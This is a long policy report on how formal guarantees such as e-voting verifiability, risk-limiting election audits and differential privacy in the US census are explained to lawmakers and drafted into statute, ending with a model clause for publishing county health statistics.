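The Swiss government spent three years on new electronic voting rules, consulting cryptographers and political scientists from several countries, and the rules took effect on July 1, 2022. Article 5 of the *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting* requires that voters and auditors be able to detect any tampering that would falsify the result, without breaking the secrecy of the vote. Every system must now have both individual and universal verifiability, even if only a small share of voters use it.

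Article 10 lists what independent examiners must check, from the cryptographic protocol to the defences against intruders. The Chancellery commissions these examiners. Under Article 3 a canton needs separate authorisation for every ballot, so officials can refuse the next one without cancelling a licence. A canton that misses a requirement can get an exception only if it justifies this, describes what it will do instead and says how it will fix the problem, and the remaining risk must be low (Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Catalogue of measures by the Confederation and cantons* (2023)).

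In their first reports, in April 2022, the examiners found the new system greatly improved but asked for further changes, some of them substantial. Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau resumed trials with the vote of June 18, 2023, and Graubünden joined them the next year.

The system's most serious failure since then came in March 2026, when officials in Basel-Stadt could not open the electronic ballot box and 2,048 votes went uncounted, nearly all from citizens living abroad. The officials tried three USB sticks with the correct code, but none worked (Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026)). The canton and the Chancellery say that the fault was in Basel's access to the system and that the encrypted votes were unharmed. Verifiability lets people detect changes to votes, but it can't ensure that the votes can be counted.

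Basel suspended its trial until the end of the year, and prosecutors opened an investigation after finding what they considered possible signs of electoral fraud. Franz Grüter, a member of parliament from the right-wing Swiss People's Party, called for an end to the whole project. The Chancellery instead asked what had gone wrong and whether it could happen elsewhere. In April, it authorised the other three cantons for the June vote after they had reviewed their procedures (Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*).

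Other cantons have continued to sign up. The government cleared Lucerne to start again in September and Neuchâtel in November, and Geneva, which once ran its own system, plans to use Swiss Post's from June 2027 (Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026)). Swiss Post confirmed six of the 85 reports from this year's hacking contest. The most serious would have affected only the voting server's availability (Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026)).

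### Audits with a risk limit

American states have taken a different route that needs no cryptography. Voters mark or print paper ballots, machines count them, and officials then check a random sample by hand. In a risk-limiting audit, which the Berkeley statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, officials keep sampling until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine result. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome, meaning one that a full hand count would overturn.

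One version works like a series of bets. Suppose Smith beat Jones 55% to 45% in the machine count, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. Each ballot for Smith multiplies the score by 1.1, and each ballot for Jones multiplies it by 0.9. They stop when the score reaches 20.

If Smith and Jones had tied, a ballot drawn at random would be equally likely to be for either of them, and the score would on average stay the same. A fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Smith had lost, the chance would be even smaller. So if Smith didn't win, the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming Smith, whatever caused the machines' error.

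If the report is correct, the logarithm of the score grows by about 0.005 per ballot, or half the square of the margin. The score has to grow to 20, whose logarithm is about 3, so the auditors need about 600 ballots on average. For a risk limit α and a margin *m*, the formula is

$$n \approx \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2}.$$

| Margin | Ballots at a 5% limit | Ballots at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 | 115 |
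| 10 points | 600 | 460 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 11,500 |
| 0.25 points | 960,000 | 740,000 |

The number of voters hardly affects how many ballots must be checked unless the sample is a large share of the total, so 600 would be enough for a city or for California. The margin has a very large effect, so a law that fixes a percentage of ballots or precincts to check, as many states' laws do, can't limit the risk. One percent of a million ballots is 10,000, which is far more than a race with a 10-point margin needs and too few for one with a 2-point margin.

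A 5% limit describes how the audit would perform if the result were wrong, so it does not mean that the announced winner has a 95% chance of being the real one.

### The name without the property

Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2017, with a risk limit of 9%. Officials rolled ten-sided dice in public to start the random selection, so that nobody could know in advance which ballots they would check.

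For several years, Virginia law called for annual audits of ballot scanners, which it described as "risk-limiting" audits. They could begin only after officials had certified the election, and they could not affect the result. A risk limit is usually defined as the largest chance that an audit will fail to correct a wrong result. Virginia's audits could never correct one, so their risk limit was 100%.

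Georgia's 2019 election law sensibly defines a risk-limiting audit as one that limits the risk of certifying a wrong outcome to an acceptable level, and a later rule caps that risk at 10%. In the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in Georgia by about a quarter of a percentage point. Because the margin was so small, sampling would have meant finding close to a million individual ballots, so officials counted all five million by hand and called the count a risk-limiting audit. It confirmed that Biden had won and turned up more than 5,000 ballots that several counties had missed.

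Stark agrees that there is no evidence of a wrong outcome, but he argues that the audit could not have confirmed the result, for two reasons. First, officials had kept such poor track of the ballots that the hand count and the two machine counts disagreed even about how many there were. Second, most people who voted in person had used a touchscreen that printed their ballot. A hacked touchscreen could print the wrong name, and even the most careful hand count would then count the wrong name. Stark had resigned over this problem in 2019 from the board of Verified Voting, a nonprofit that was helping Georgia try out audits.

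Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state, maintains that three counts with the same winner settle the question. His office also points out that voters can read the printed names before handing in the ballot, and that tampering would require physical access to the machines. The counts are good evidence that the scanners read the paper correctly, but not that the paper matched voters' choices. Evidence for that depends on voters noticing errors.

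Voters are not good at catching errors on their printed ballots. In a University of Michigan mock election, the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot, and only about 7% of participants told a poll worker without being prompted to check. To erase Biden's 2020 lead in Georgia, a hacker would have had to switch about 6,000 votes. If voters had reported errors at the same rate, about 400 people would have complained, spread over more than 2,000 polling places. Poll workers could easily have assumed they had pressed the wrong button.

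In 2024 Georgia's legislature voted to stop counting printed ballots by their barcodes, which voters can't read. This makes the machine count easier to check, but it does not answer Stark's objection, since the people who counted by hand in 2020 already read the names. Ballots that voters mark by pen would answer it, and about a quarter of Georgia's voters, those who voted by mail, had already used them in 2020.

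### Why the Swiss could correct their mistake

Swiss officials understood the mathematics no better than their counterparts in Sydney or Atlanta, and their auditors had approved a system whose proofs an insider could forge. But the Swiss regulation already stated what the system had to withstand. Swiss Post replied that an attacker would need insiders, which was no defence because the regulation assumed only that one component was honest. The Electoral Commission in New South Wales gave much the same reply, but there was no comparable rule to test it against.

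Publication mattered even more, because it brought in researchers whom neither Swiss Post nor the government had chosen. The regulation allowed anyone to examine the code and publish what they found, and within weeks these researchers found what the paid auditors had missed. They also exposed the same problem in New South Wales's system, whose code was not open to them.

The effect of the power to suspend is harder to judge. The Chancellery did not have to use it in 2019 because Swiss Post withdrew its system first, but the company knew that the system no longer met the legal conditions for authorisation. Critics of Georgia's touchscreens had no such power to rely on. They sued in 2017, and in March 2025 a federal judge ended the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without ordering any change to the machines.

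The Swiss approach was hardest on citizens abroad, whose postal ballots often arrive too late to count. None of them could vote online for almost four years, until June 2023.

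## How do lawmakers come to understand a mathematical claim?

Lawmakers usually hear about a mathematical guarantee from someone with a stake in it, such as an agency, a company or one side of a lawsuit, or from reporters and their own aides. All these people have to shorten the statement, and what they leave out depends on who they are. Few lawmakers get an unprompted correction like the one Swiss officials received, when cryptographers they had not hired told them that an insider could forge the proofs in their voting system.

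### What each route leaves out

Companies and reporters tend not to say which system a privacy guarantee applies to. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 public descriptions of differential privacy in December 2019: 36 from industry (including the Census Bureau), 30 from news outlets and 10 from academic work. Most did not make clear whether the organisation holds people's exact answers. In the "local" model, which includes randomised response, people add noise to their own answers, so the organisation never holds the exact ones. In the "central" model, which the Census Bureau used, the organisation holds the exact answers, and a thief who breaks in gets them all. The researchers generally had to read a company's technical documentation to find out which model it used.

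In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Apple, Google and the Census Bureau used differential privacy "to limit the amount of personal information that is shared with an organization". This is true of Apple, whose phones add noise to data before sending it, but not of the bureau, which requires everyone to give it exact answers.

Agencies tend to describe a privacy guarantee without giving the number that sets its strength. In a November 2019 paper, the Census Bureau's Michael Hawes wrote that differential privacy lets the bureau add "a precisely calibrated amount of noise" to control the privacy risk. This description is fair, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the remaining risk was large or small. Think-tank primers rely on what agencies tell their writers. In *Balancing Data Utility and Confidentiality in the 2020 US Census* (2019), a primer for the institute Data & Society,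 the technology researcher danah boyd wrote that the method would guarantee "a qualified level of privacy protection". "Qualified" was accurate, but she couldn't say how strong the protection would be, because the bureau did not choose its final value for that number, called epsilon, until June 2021.

In court, each side picks its own experts. When Alabama sued over the Census Bureau's privacy method, a group of privacy experts filed a brief explaining why differential privacy was the right response to reconstruction, but they did not defend the system the bureau had built (boyd and Sarathy, 2022, *Differential Perspectives*). A judge could easily take support for differential privacy as support for the bureau's software. One of the paid experts in the case told the Associated Press that the inventors of differential privacy regarded an epsilon as high as the bureau's as pointless. He gave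 the number without stating the assumptions that make it a worst case, such as an attacker who knows everyone else's answers.

Witnesses at a hearing have only a few minutes to speak, and they usually cut the assumptions first. Stuart Russell's phrase "provably safe" was far easier to remember than the pages of conditions around it. Aides then turn this material into memos for legislators. Those memos rarely become public, so outsiders can't check what they omit.

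### Four years among census users

boyd did ethnographic fieldwork on the census for four years, including 47 interviews about the privacy dispute. Jayshree Sarathy, a computer scientist, had contributed to open-source software for differential privacy. They showed drafts of their essay to 54 people on different sides, and attributed a view to a group only if they had at least three examples and few or no counterexamples. They published it while the dispute was still running. Neither was a complete outsider, since the bureau gave boyd access to its work and partly funded Sarathy. Their evidence is strong on what people believed and felt, and weaker on what caused it.

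Census data users such as demographers, city planners and redistricting specialists treated the published 2010 figures as the truth. Many seemed not to know that the bureau had been deliberately altering data since 1990. To let them judge the new system, the bureau ran it on the confidential 2010 records and released the results. Outsiders could compare these only with the published figures, which swapping had already changed.

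Suppose 20 residents of a block told the bureau that they were Asian. The bureau published 17 after swapping, and the new system produced 19. The new figure is off by one and the old figure by three, but an outsider who compares 19 with 17 finds an error of two and blames the noise.

Bureau scientists tried to explain this and made matters worse. Users felt that the bureau was defending its new method by exposing errors in figures it had long asked them to trust. Swapping had not damaged their trust, because few people knew about it and nobody outside the bureau could measure its effects. Some officials began to wonder whether their openness was being used against them.

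The bureau's attempt to keep the data easy to read also backfired. It wanted its system to produce records of whole people, partly because its other software needed them and partly because negative or fractional people would confuse the public, lawyers and judges. Converting the noisy counts into such records introduced bias. Specialists in differential privacy then asked for the raw noisy counts to check the system, but some lawyers feared that a second set of census figures would complicate redistricting, and releasing the counts also posed technical problems for the bureau. Without the counts, the specialists would not vouch for the system, and most privacy groups also stayed silent.

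### Would better communication have helped?

boyd and Sarathy conclude that better communication alone will not repair the damage, and neither will technical debate or lawsuits. In their view the census rests on a shared "statistical imaginary", a picture of its figures as a neutral count of individuals. Differential privacy treats the same figures as estimates whose uncertainty someone has to manage. Anyone who holds the older picture will hear an explanation of that uncertainty as an admission that the figures are wrong.

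Much of what has happened fits their claim. After the first complaints, the bureau added blog posts, newsletters, webinars and new rounds of test data, and hostility grew. In 2025, Senator Banks was still attributing errors in the state totals to the noise. The 2026 order then enforced the older view, since the bureau's acting director took it to mean publishing more or less what the bureau collects. The argument has continued. In September, *Today's Census News is a Big Deal* (boyd, 2026) predicted that the order would bring less data, worse data or less privacy. In October, *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) introduced a Harvard panel on the census by describing groups mobilising against planned changes to the 2030 count.

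The Census Bureau communicated badly, so its failure is weak evidence of what good communication could do. According to Alabama, the bureau's first notice to data users in 2018 did not mention differential privacy. The bureau published program code when most users wanted figures, and then gave them figures that they had no fair way to evaluate. It could have compared the errors from differential privacy and from swapping, the older method, against the confidential records. That would have revealed how much swapping had distorted the old data, an amount the bureau kept secret to protect the method.

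Some critics responded to evidence. Christopher Kenny and colleagues, whose 2021 paper had attacked the Census Bureau's new privacy method, found two years later that the processed data were about as accurate as swapped data. The bureau also fixed some problems that users found, such as the treatment of reservations. So boyd and Sarathy are right about opponents like Alabama's lawyers, who held that any deliberate change to the count was unlawful, but less convincing about a planner who only wanted to know whether her town's figures were usable. As they acknowledge, the 2020 census also went through a pandemic, a fight over a citizenship question and several lawsuits, so nobody can say how much of the lost trust was due to the bureau's openness about adding noise.

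### What readers take from a description

Fieldwork can't easily separate a poor explanation from an unwelcome one. An experiment can, by giving people different wordings at random.

Cummings and colleagues surveyed 2,424 American online workers in two groups. They asked everyone to imagine sharing either their salary with a pay-transparency project or their medical records with a research charity. The first group said which possible leaks they would want to understand before deciding whether to share. In the second group, some people read nothing about privacy, and the rest read one of six short descriptions of differential privacy, which the researchers based on 76 descriptions they had collected. Everyone in the second group then judged which leaks could happen.

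One description included the words "individuals incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". The last column of the table shows how much this description multiplied the odds that a reader thought a leak was impossible. For example, if half of the people who read nothing believed that hackers could not get their data, about 72% of those who read the description would believe it.

| Who might learn the information | People who cared | Does a typical central system prevent it? | Effect of the wording on the odds of feeling safe |
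|---|---|---|---|
| Another organisation that receives the data | 60% | No | × 2.3 |
| The organisation that collects it | 55% | No | No clear effect |
| A hacker | 52% | No | × 2.6 |
| A data analyst inside the organisation | 44% | No | × 2.5 |
| Readers of published charts | 41% | Yes | × 2.4 |
| The police, with a court order | 40% | No | × 1.9 |

A local system would prevent all six leaks. A central system like the bureau's prevents only one, which was among those people cared about least, but the wording persuaded people that they were safe from four of the leaks it does not prevent. Title 13 protects census records from the police, and noise does not.

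None of the six descriptions mentioned epsilon. Specialists regard it as indispensable, and participants in *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study for a proposed privacy label, agreed that a label should show epsilon, delta and related measures such as rho. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary readers can use epsilon. In the study, 963 American adults were asked to imagine a staff survey on whether their manager supports them. The participant wants to answer "no", every colleague will answer "yes", and the manager may retaliate. The company adds noise to the count of "no" answers and sends the manager the result.

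The true count is 1 if the reader says "no" and 0 if the reader stays out, so the manager does best to suspect the reader whenever the reported count is above one half. With the standard kind of noise, the chance that the manager guesses wrongly is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon/2}.$$

This turns epsilon into something that anyone can compare.

| Epsilon | Reports in 100 that cast suspicion if the reader stays out | Reports in 100 that cast suspicion if the reader says "no" |
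|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Some people read these odds as text, others read the text and also saw the odds as a grid of 100 small icons, and a third group instead saw five sample reports for each choice. Everyone then answered two true-or-false questions about the risk. The odds of a better score were 4.7 times as high with text as with sample reports, and 7.6 times as high with text and icons. People also became less willing to answer truthfully or take part as epsilon rose, so they responded sensibly to epsilon once they could understand it.

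People were poor judges of their own understanding. They felt they understood the protection no better with any of the three explanations than with an older description that omitted epsilon. The sample reports, which people understood worst, made them the most willing to share data. An official who asks a minister whether a briefing was clear may therefore learn very little about what the minister understood.

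The odds are simple because the survey publishes one count and the manager knows every other answer. If the bureau had used its epsilon of 17.14 on one such count, the manager would guess wrong about once in 10,000 reports. The bureau instead spread it over billions of counts, and no real attacker knows everyone else's answers. A census briefing that used this format would need to describe a more realistic attacker, or it would frighten people with a situation none of them is in.

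### How well do politicians reason about probability?

The people in these experiments were not lawmakers, but the Royal Statistical Society has twice had pollsters ask British MPs for the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses. The answer is a half times a half, or 25%. In 2011, 40% of 97 MPs got it right, and in the winter of 2021–22, 52% of 101 did. Masters explains in *Behind the numbers* that the improvement is likely but uncertain, because the samples were small. The pollsters also changed the wording and moved from face-to-face interviews to an online survey. MPs did better than the public. Only one in four of 2,001 British adults gave the right answer, according to the society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of the public*.

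The second survey also included a question closer to the problems in this report. It asked MPs how likely you are to have a virus if you test positive on a test that wrongly flags one uninfected person in 1,000. The right answer was that there is not enough information, and 16% of MPs chose it, about the same share as if they had picked at random from the six options.

The question leaves out the base rate, the proportion of people who are infected, and without it nobody can work out what share of positive results are correct. An MP who answered "99.9%" would probably also accept a low error rate as proof that a message scanner's alarms are reliable.

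Experience in Parliament may help. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs*, 68% of MPs who entered Parliament between 2001 and 2009 got the coin question right, compared with 38% of those elected in 2019, though these subgroups were tiny.

Politicians can also misread numbers they are able to interpret. In experiments published in 2019, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish local politicians to compare how satisfied people were with two providers of a public service. Some saw neutral labels, and others learned that one provider was public and the other private. Politicians misread the figures more often when the correct reading went against their views on privatisation. Those views had more influence when the researchers supplied more evidence.

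This supports boyd and Sarathy's doubts about explanation, but only where politicians have already taken a side. Few politicians had an opinion on differential privacy in 2017. By 2025 it had become part of an argument about which party held too many seats. If the Danish result carries over, a careful briefing would have done much more good in 2017 than in 2025.

Surveys about AI mostly ask politicians how well they think they understand it. In a YouGov poll of more than 100 MPs in May 2023, 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society (Appraise, *MP survey 2023*, 2023). Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate it (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*). *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that many local policymakers felt underprepared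 to make decisions about AI. When Zambia's National Assembly surveyed its members and staff, 47% indicated that they understood the privacy concerns and 92% wanted continuous training, according to the IPU, the international organisation of parliaments. It is encouraging that so many admit they don't know enough, but those who feel confident may not understand more than the others.

Almost no study has tested lawmakers on a formal guarantee. The experiments on differential privacy used online panels, and the studies of politicians used questions about coins, virus tests and satisfaction scores. In a simple experiment, researchers could show each legislator, at random, either an agency's usual wording or a set of odds, then ask whether a hacker, a court or a reader of the tables could learn someone's answers. For now, any claim about what lawmakers would conclude is an extrapolation from studies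 of other people or other questions.

### Who advises the legislature?

Legislators who can't judge a guarantee themselves can ask experts. From 1972 the US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), with a board split evenly between the parties. It consulted outside experts and set out options without telling members how to vote. In 1988 the OTA examined the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield and warned of a significant chance that it would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 to cut spending, and attempts to revive it have failed.

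Other bodies now do parts of its work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. Britain's Parliament has had a small science and technology office since 1989 that writes short briefings for members.

Such advisers could have told members of Congress in an afternoon that the state totals contained no added noise. That would have helped undecided members who asked. It might not have helped Banks, who already had the correct information in a memorandum he cited.

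Courts have less help, since federal judges may appoint a neutral expert but rarely do. The Alabama judges did not resolve the two sides' disagreement over what differential privacy does. JASON, a group of outside scientists who advise the government, did review the census system, but for the Census Bureau rather than for Congress or the courts. It found in 2022 that the system's complexity had undermined the openness the bureau wanted.

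## How can a guarantee be explained and written into law without distortion?

Good advice helps a legislature only if the bill reflects it accurately. The bill's wording determines who will later decide how much protection is enough. Drafters can specify a technique, a formal property, an outcome, or a standard that someone else maintains, and existing rules include examples of each.

| What the drafters name | A real clause | Who decides how much protection is enough |
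|---|---|---|
| A technique | American data-security rules offer "differential privacy techniques" as one way to comply | The company that sets epsilon |
| A formal property | A Georgia rule caps the risk limit of an election audit at 10% | The officials who wrote the number |
| An outcome | The EU's Digital Markets Act makes Google share "anonymised" search data with rivals | Google, until a regulator or court disagrees |
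| The state of the art | The EU's AI Act ties the marking of AI output to "the generally acknowledged state of the art" | Whoever writes the technical standards |

The American data-security rules combine several of these choices. They cover companies whose contracts, hiring or investments could give China, Russia and a few other countries access to Americans' sensitive data. The technical part, *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, requires companies to keep those countries from getting data that they could link to a person. Hunton's *CISA Publishes Security Requirements Pursuant to EO 14117 for DOJ Rulemaking*, a law firm's summary, lists differential privacy among the permitted techniques but mentions no epsilon. A company could set epsilon at 50 and truthfully report that it had used differential privacy.

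If a company's combination of measures proves insufficient, CISA considers it "invalid" for protecting the data in future. This outcome clause is the backstop, but it applies to a weak epsilon only after somebody notices the weakness, and by then the data may be abroad.

A ban on a named technique also blocks later improvements to it, so the Commerce Department's 2026 order on noise rules out any better noise method that researchers invent.

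Clauses that specify an outcome last longer than clauses that specify a method. Title 13 has forbidden publications from which someone's data "can be identified" through three generations of census methods, and Congress never had to amend it to fit a new one. The drawback is that the Census Bureau's staff had to decide what the words meant, and their interpretation changed.

When a law refers to a standard, specialists can update the details, but the updates do not always take effect automatically. The Justice Department incorporated CISA's requirements into its own rules by reference, following a plan recorded in the Federal Register (2025). U.S. federal rules that incorporate a standard this way adopt one fixed edition, so a better version from CISA would not apply until the Justice Department amended its rule.

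A formal property is the only one of these choices that someone can check with a proof. It is also the hardest to draft, because every part has to be right.

### What NIST tells an evaluator to ask

NIST's guidelines on evaluating differential privacy guarantees are the most useful checklist for explaining a guarantee and writing it into law without distortion. Near and Darais published the final version in March 2025 with Naomi Lefkovitz and Gary Howarth of NIST, and its intended readers include policymakers (NIST 2025).

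In the December 2023 draft, Near and Darais arrange a privacy claim as a pyramid. Epsilon is at the top, followed by the unit of protection, then the algorithms, their accuracy and the security of the system, with decisions about whom to trust and what data to collect at the bottom. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it, so an evaluator has to examine them all. A legislator's aide could put the draft's "privacy hazards" to an agency as questions.

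| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What does the guarantee protect, a person or an event? | Data that protect each taxi trip can still reveal where a regular passenger lives |
| Does the limit on each person's data reset? | A daily limit hides what someone did on Tuesday, but not what they do every day |
| Who holds the exact data? | If that organisation leaks them, the guarantee is worthless |
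| Can outsiders write their own queries? | Someone could write one that runs slowly only if Joe is in the data, and time it |
| Who wrote the software? | Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a little noise added to a huge number can vanish |
| What else has the agency published from these data? | Exact figures released separately get no protection |
| Did the agency need to collect the data? | Noise is no excuse for collecting more |

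Near and Darais consider the unit of protection more important in many ways than epsilon. They imagine a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. A rival wants to know whether that customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Suppose the stand protects each purchase with an epsilon of 0.1, which sounds strict. The two ranges are about 170 purchases apart, so the epsilons add up to 17, and the guarantee puts almost no limit on what the rival can learn.

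A drafter can also go wrong by leaving out delta. The guidelines include one guarantee that a company could report, for the same software, either as an epsilon of 1.45 with a delta of 1 in 100 or as an epsilon of 4.39 with a delta of 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. If a law capped epsilon at 2 and didn't mention delta, the company would pass if it reported the first pair and fail if it reported the second.

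The draft itself misdescribed the guarantee by leaving out epsilon, as politicians and reporters do. Near and Darais reasoned that nobody can re-identify a person whose data are absent, and concluded that an attack "will not be successful even if X does contribute data". But an attacker can guess correctly by luck about someone who isn't in the data, and the definition lets that chance grow by a factor of up to *e* to the epsilon when the person's data are included. Howarth told NIST that the changes for the final version made the language more precise.

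A statute could not simply order agencies to "comply with" these guidelines, because they set no threshold for compliance. The draft lists the choice of epsilon as an open research question, and Howarth warned of "many gray areas" in applying the method. Near and Darais describe their work as a first step towards a standard that auditors could use for certification.

### Public registers of epsilon

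Without a standard, officials might start from the numbers that other organisations have chosen. Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" for this purpose in 2019. For several years the nearest thing to it was Damien Desfontaines's web page *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. It gives a main entry only to projects that publish both their parameters and their unit of protection. Projects that only mention the technique go at the end.

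A fuller register of differential privacy deployments was announced in September 2025 and had more than 30 entries by December. The Irish company Oblivious had built a prototype in 2024, and Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, designed a more detailed way to describe each use. According to OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, they filled their version with 21 real cases, and much of that work went into the new register. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* names Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office among the organisations that have reported their own uses.

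In *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) propose that NIST host the register and that a public working group check entries. NIST took comments until December 5, 2025, and had not made a final decision when Harvard announced the launch. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which forbids the Census Bureau to add noise, so the department may end up running a public register of organisations that add noise.

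The proposed register would let lawmakers ask why one company offers weaker protection than others with similar data. But it would record what organisations do, which may not be safe. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues acknowledge that a few published values are already becoming benchmarks for engineers. If ten companies use an epsilon of 8, an eleventh will look responsible using the same value, whatever the risk to its customers. Companies with embarrassing values also have the least reason to submit an entry. A regulator can use the register to find good questions, but can't justify a limit by pointing to the average epsilon.

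### Who should choose the number?

Suppose a state health department wants to publish, every year, how many residents of each of its 60 counties received treatment for addiction. It counts each person once a year, in their home county, and adds random noise to the count. Some people need treatment year after year, so the department decides to protect each person across five years of tables and divides epsilon equally among them. With the standard kind of noise, 95% of the county figures will fall within

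$$\frac{5 \ln 20}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{15}{\varepsilon}$$

people of the recorded count. The department's statisticians can therefore work out what each choice would mean before anyone makes it.

| Epsilon over five years | A 10% suspicion that someone had treatment can rise to | 95% of county figures are within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 30 people |
| 1 | 23% | 15 people |
| 2 | 45% | 7 or 8 people |
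| 5 | 94% | 3 people |

An elected or accountable official, such as the state's health secretary, should choose the row. The official has to weigh a patient's risk of exposure against a county's need for good figures, which takes no mathematical training. The statisticians should choose the kind of noise, write the software and report the error, because an official who picks the method may get a less accurate table for the same risk.

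Politicians could misuse the power to set epsilon. A governor could demand so much noise that the addiction figures became useless just before an election, or so little that patients lost their protection. But politicians already have this power, and the noise ban shows that they can use it without defending any number. Publishing epsilon at least identifies the official responsible for it. The law can reduce the risk of changes timed to an election by fixing the limit for several years in advance. It should also stop any later increase from applying to records that people have already handed over.

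The opposite objection is that experts have long hidden value choices inside parameters, and choosing a row doesn't reveal all of them. Suppose the state also wants a statewide total. With an epsilon of 1, adding up the 60 noisy county figures gives a total within about 107 people of the truth 95% of the time. If the statisticians instead use half of each year's epsilon for a separate statewide figure, that figure will be within 30, but the margin of error for each county will double to 30. The state budget office would prefer the second plan and a rural clinic the first, but a statistician could choose either plan in one line of code without the office or the clinic knowing.

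A census has billions of noisy counts, so officials can't decide every such question. They can name the most important uses, set a maximum error for each, and let statisticians divide epsilon among the tables. The Census Bureau's own officials chose a target of this kind for redistricting data. Dwork told Harvard SEAS that using differential privacy is always a policy decision, and that general audiences still begin by asking her how to choose epsilon.

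### Rewriting one clause

Suppose the state's legislature adds a sentence to the health department's budget act: "The system shall use differential privacy to ensure that no individual can be identified." This sentence omits or misstates every part of the guarantee, though many people would find it clear and strict.

- *Property.* The act doesn't define "identified", and as with Title 13, no useful table could meet the broadest reading.
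- *Unit.* "Individual" could cover one year of a patient's records or all of them. If the department spent an epsilon of 1 every year, someone in treatment for five years would have a total of 5.
- *Number.* There isn't one, so an epsilon of 50 complies.
- *Assumptions.* Nothing obliges the department to keep the noise secret, and anyone who learned it could subtract it.
- *Object.* "The system" includes the database of patients, which differential privacy does not protect from hackers.

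The words "to ensure" also cause a problem because they join two different duties. If a reporter correctly works out that a mayor had treatment, a judge could reasonably accept either the department's argument that the act required only the use of differential privacy or the mayor's argument that the department had to prevent identification and failed.

The legislature could write this instead, after the health secretary has chosen the second row of the table:

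1. The department shall publish county treatment figures only by a method under which adding or removing one person's records changes the probability of any set of published results by a factor of at most *e* to the power epsilon.
2. One person's records means all their treatment records from 2027 to 2031, in every county.
3. Epsilon shall not exceed 1 in total, with a delta of zero, for everything the department publishes from those records.
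4. The department shall keep the records and the noise secret, and shall generate the noise with a source of randomness that the reviewer has approved.
5. This section covers published figures. The state's data-security act governs the stored records.
6. Each county figure shall have at least a 95% chance of being within 15 people of the recorded count, and the department shall print that margin beside it.
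7. If the department cannot meet both limits, it shall publish fewer tables and report this to the legislature. It shall not raise epsilon.
8. The state auditor shall appoint a reviewer from outside the department to check the proof and the software before the first release. The department shall publish the software, and the reviewer shall publish the findings.
9. These limits expire on December 31, 2032. No later increase in epsilon shall apply to records from 2027 to 2031.

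Anyone can check whether the department meets the accuracy duty without seeing any patient's record, because the size of the noise is public. The seventh paragraph matters most in practice. If the department later wanted a table by age as well, it would have to split its epsilon between the two tables and would miss the accuracy target, so the choice would go back to the legislature. The eighth draws on experience in Switzerland, where outsiders reading published code found flaws that the appointed auditors had missed.

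The text doesn't help a patient decide whether to seek treatment. A clinic could give patients this version: "If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that you had treatment, including your records in these figures could raise that to at most 23%. They might still find out in other ways." This version includes a number and a limit of the guarantee, and takes about fifteen seconds to read.

### The case against formal definitions in statute

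Formal definitions become outdated. If a legislature had written *k*-anonymity into a statute around 2000, when it was a leading formal definition of privacy, publishers might still be complying with it long after researchers had shown its weakness. Even a sound definition can become wasteful when applied to other data. The rewritten clause sets delta at zero, which does little harm with five small tables. But if the department copied the clause into a law on a large survey in which each person affects 1,000 published figures, the standard method would need to add noise with a typical size of about 1,400 to every figure. Allowing a delta of one in a million would cut that to about 170, with the same epsilon of 1.

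Drafters can limit this damage by putting only the acceptable risk and the maximum error in the statute. The formula can go into a regulation that has an expiry date and includes a power to accept any method the reviewer finds at least as protective.

Formal definitions also favour organisations that employ specialists. Near and Darais write that differential privacy, like cryptography, is easy to implement incorrectly, and they advise using well-tested software libraries. Apple can do that more easily than a county clinic. A law could let small publishers release less detail instead, or have a state agency run the software for them, though the clinic would lose some control over its own figures either way.

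The most serious objection is that officials may let a number replace their judgement. An official who has confirmed that epsilon is 1 may never ask whether the department should be collecting names at all. Near and Darais worry about "privacy theater", measures that only appear to protect people. A legal definition can also forbid publishing something harmless, such as an exact local election result. No wording fully solves these problems. A formal limit is much better suited to large, repeated releases of statistics than to a single spreadsheet that a hospital sends to one researcher under contract, because people can't judge how much many tables reveal together without calculating it.

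### Has clearer wording changed a decision?

There is little direct evidence on how to explain a guarantee or write it into law without distortion. The Census Bureau raised its epsilon after it published test data and users complained, but those users were reacting to errors in the data for their own towns, not to a better explanation of the guarantee. Switzerland's written requirement for conclusive proofs did affect what happened to Swiss Post's voting system.

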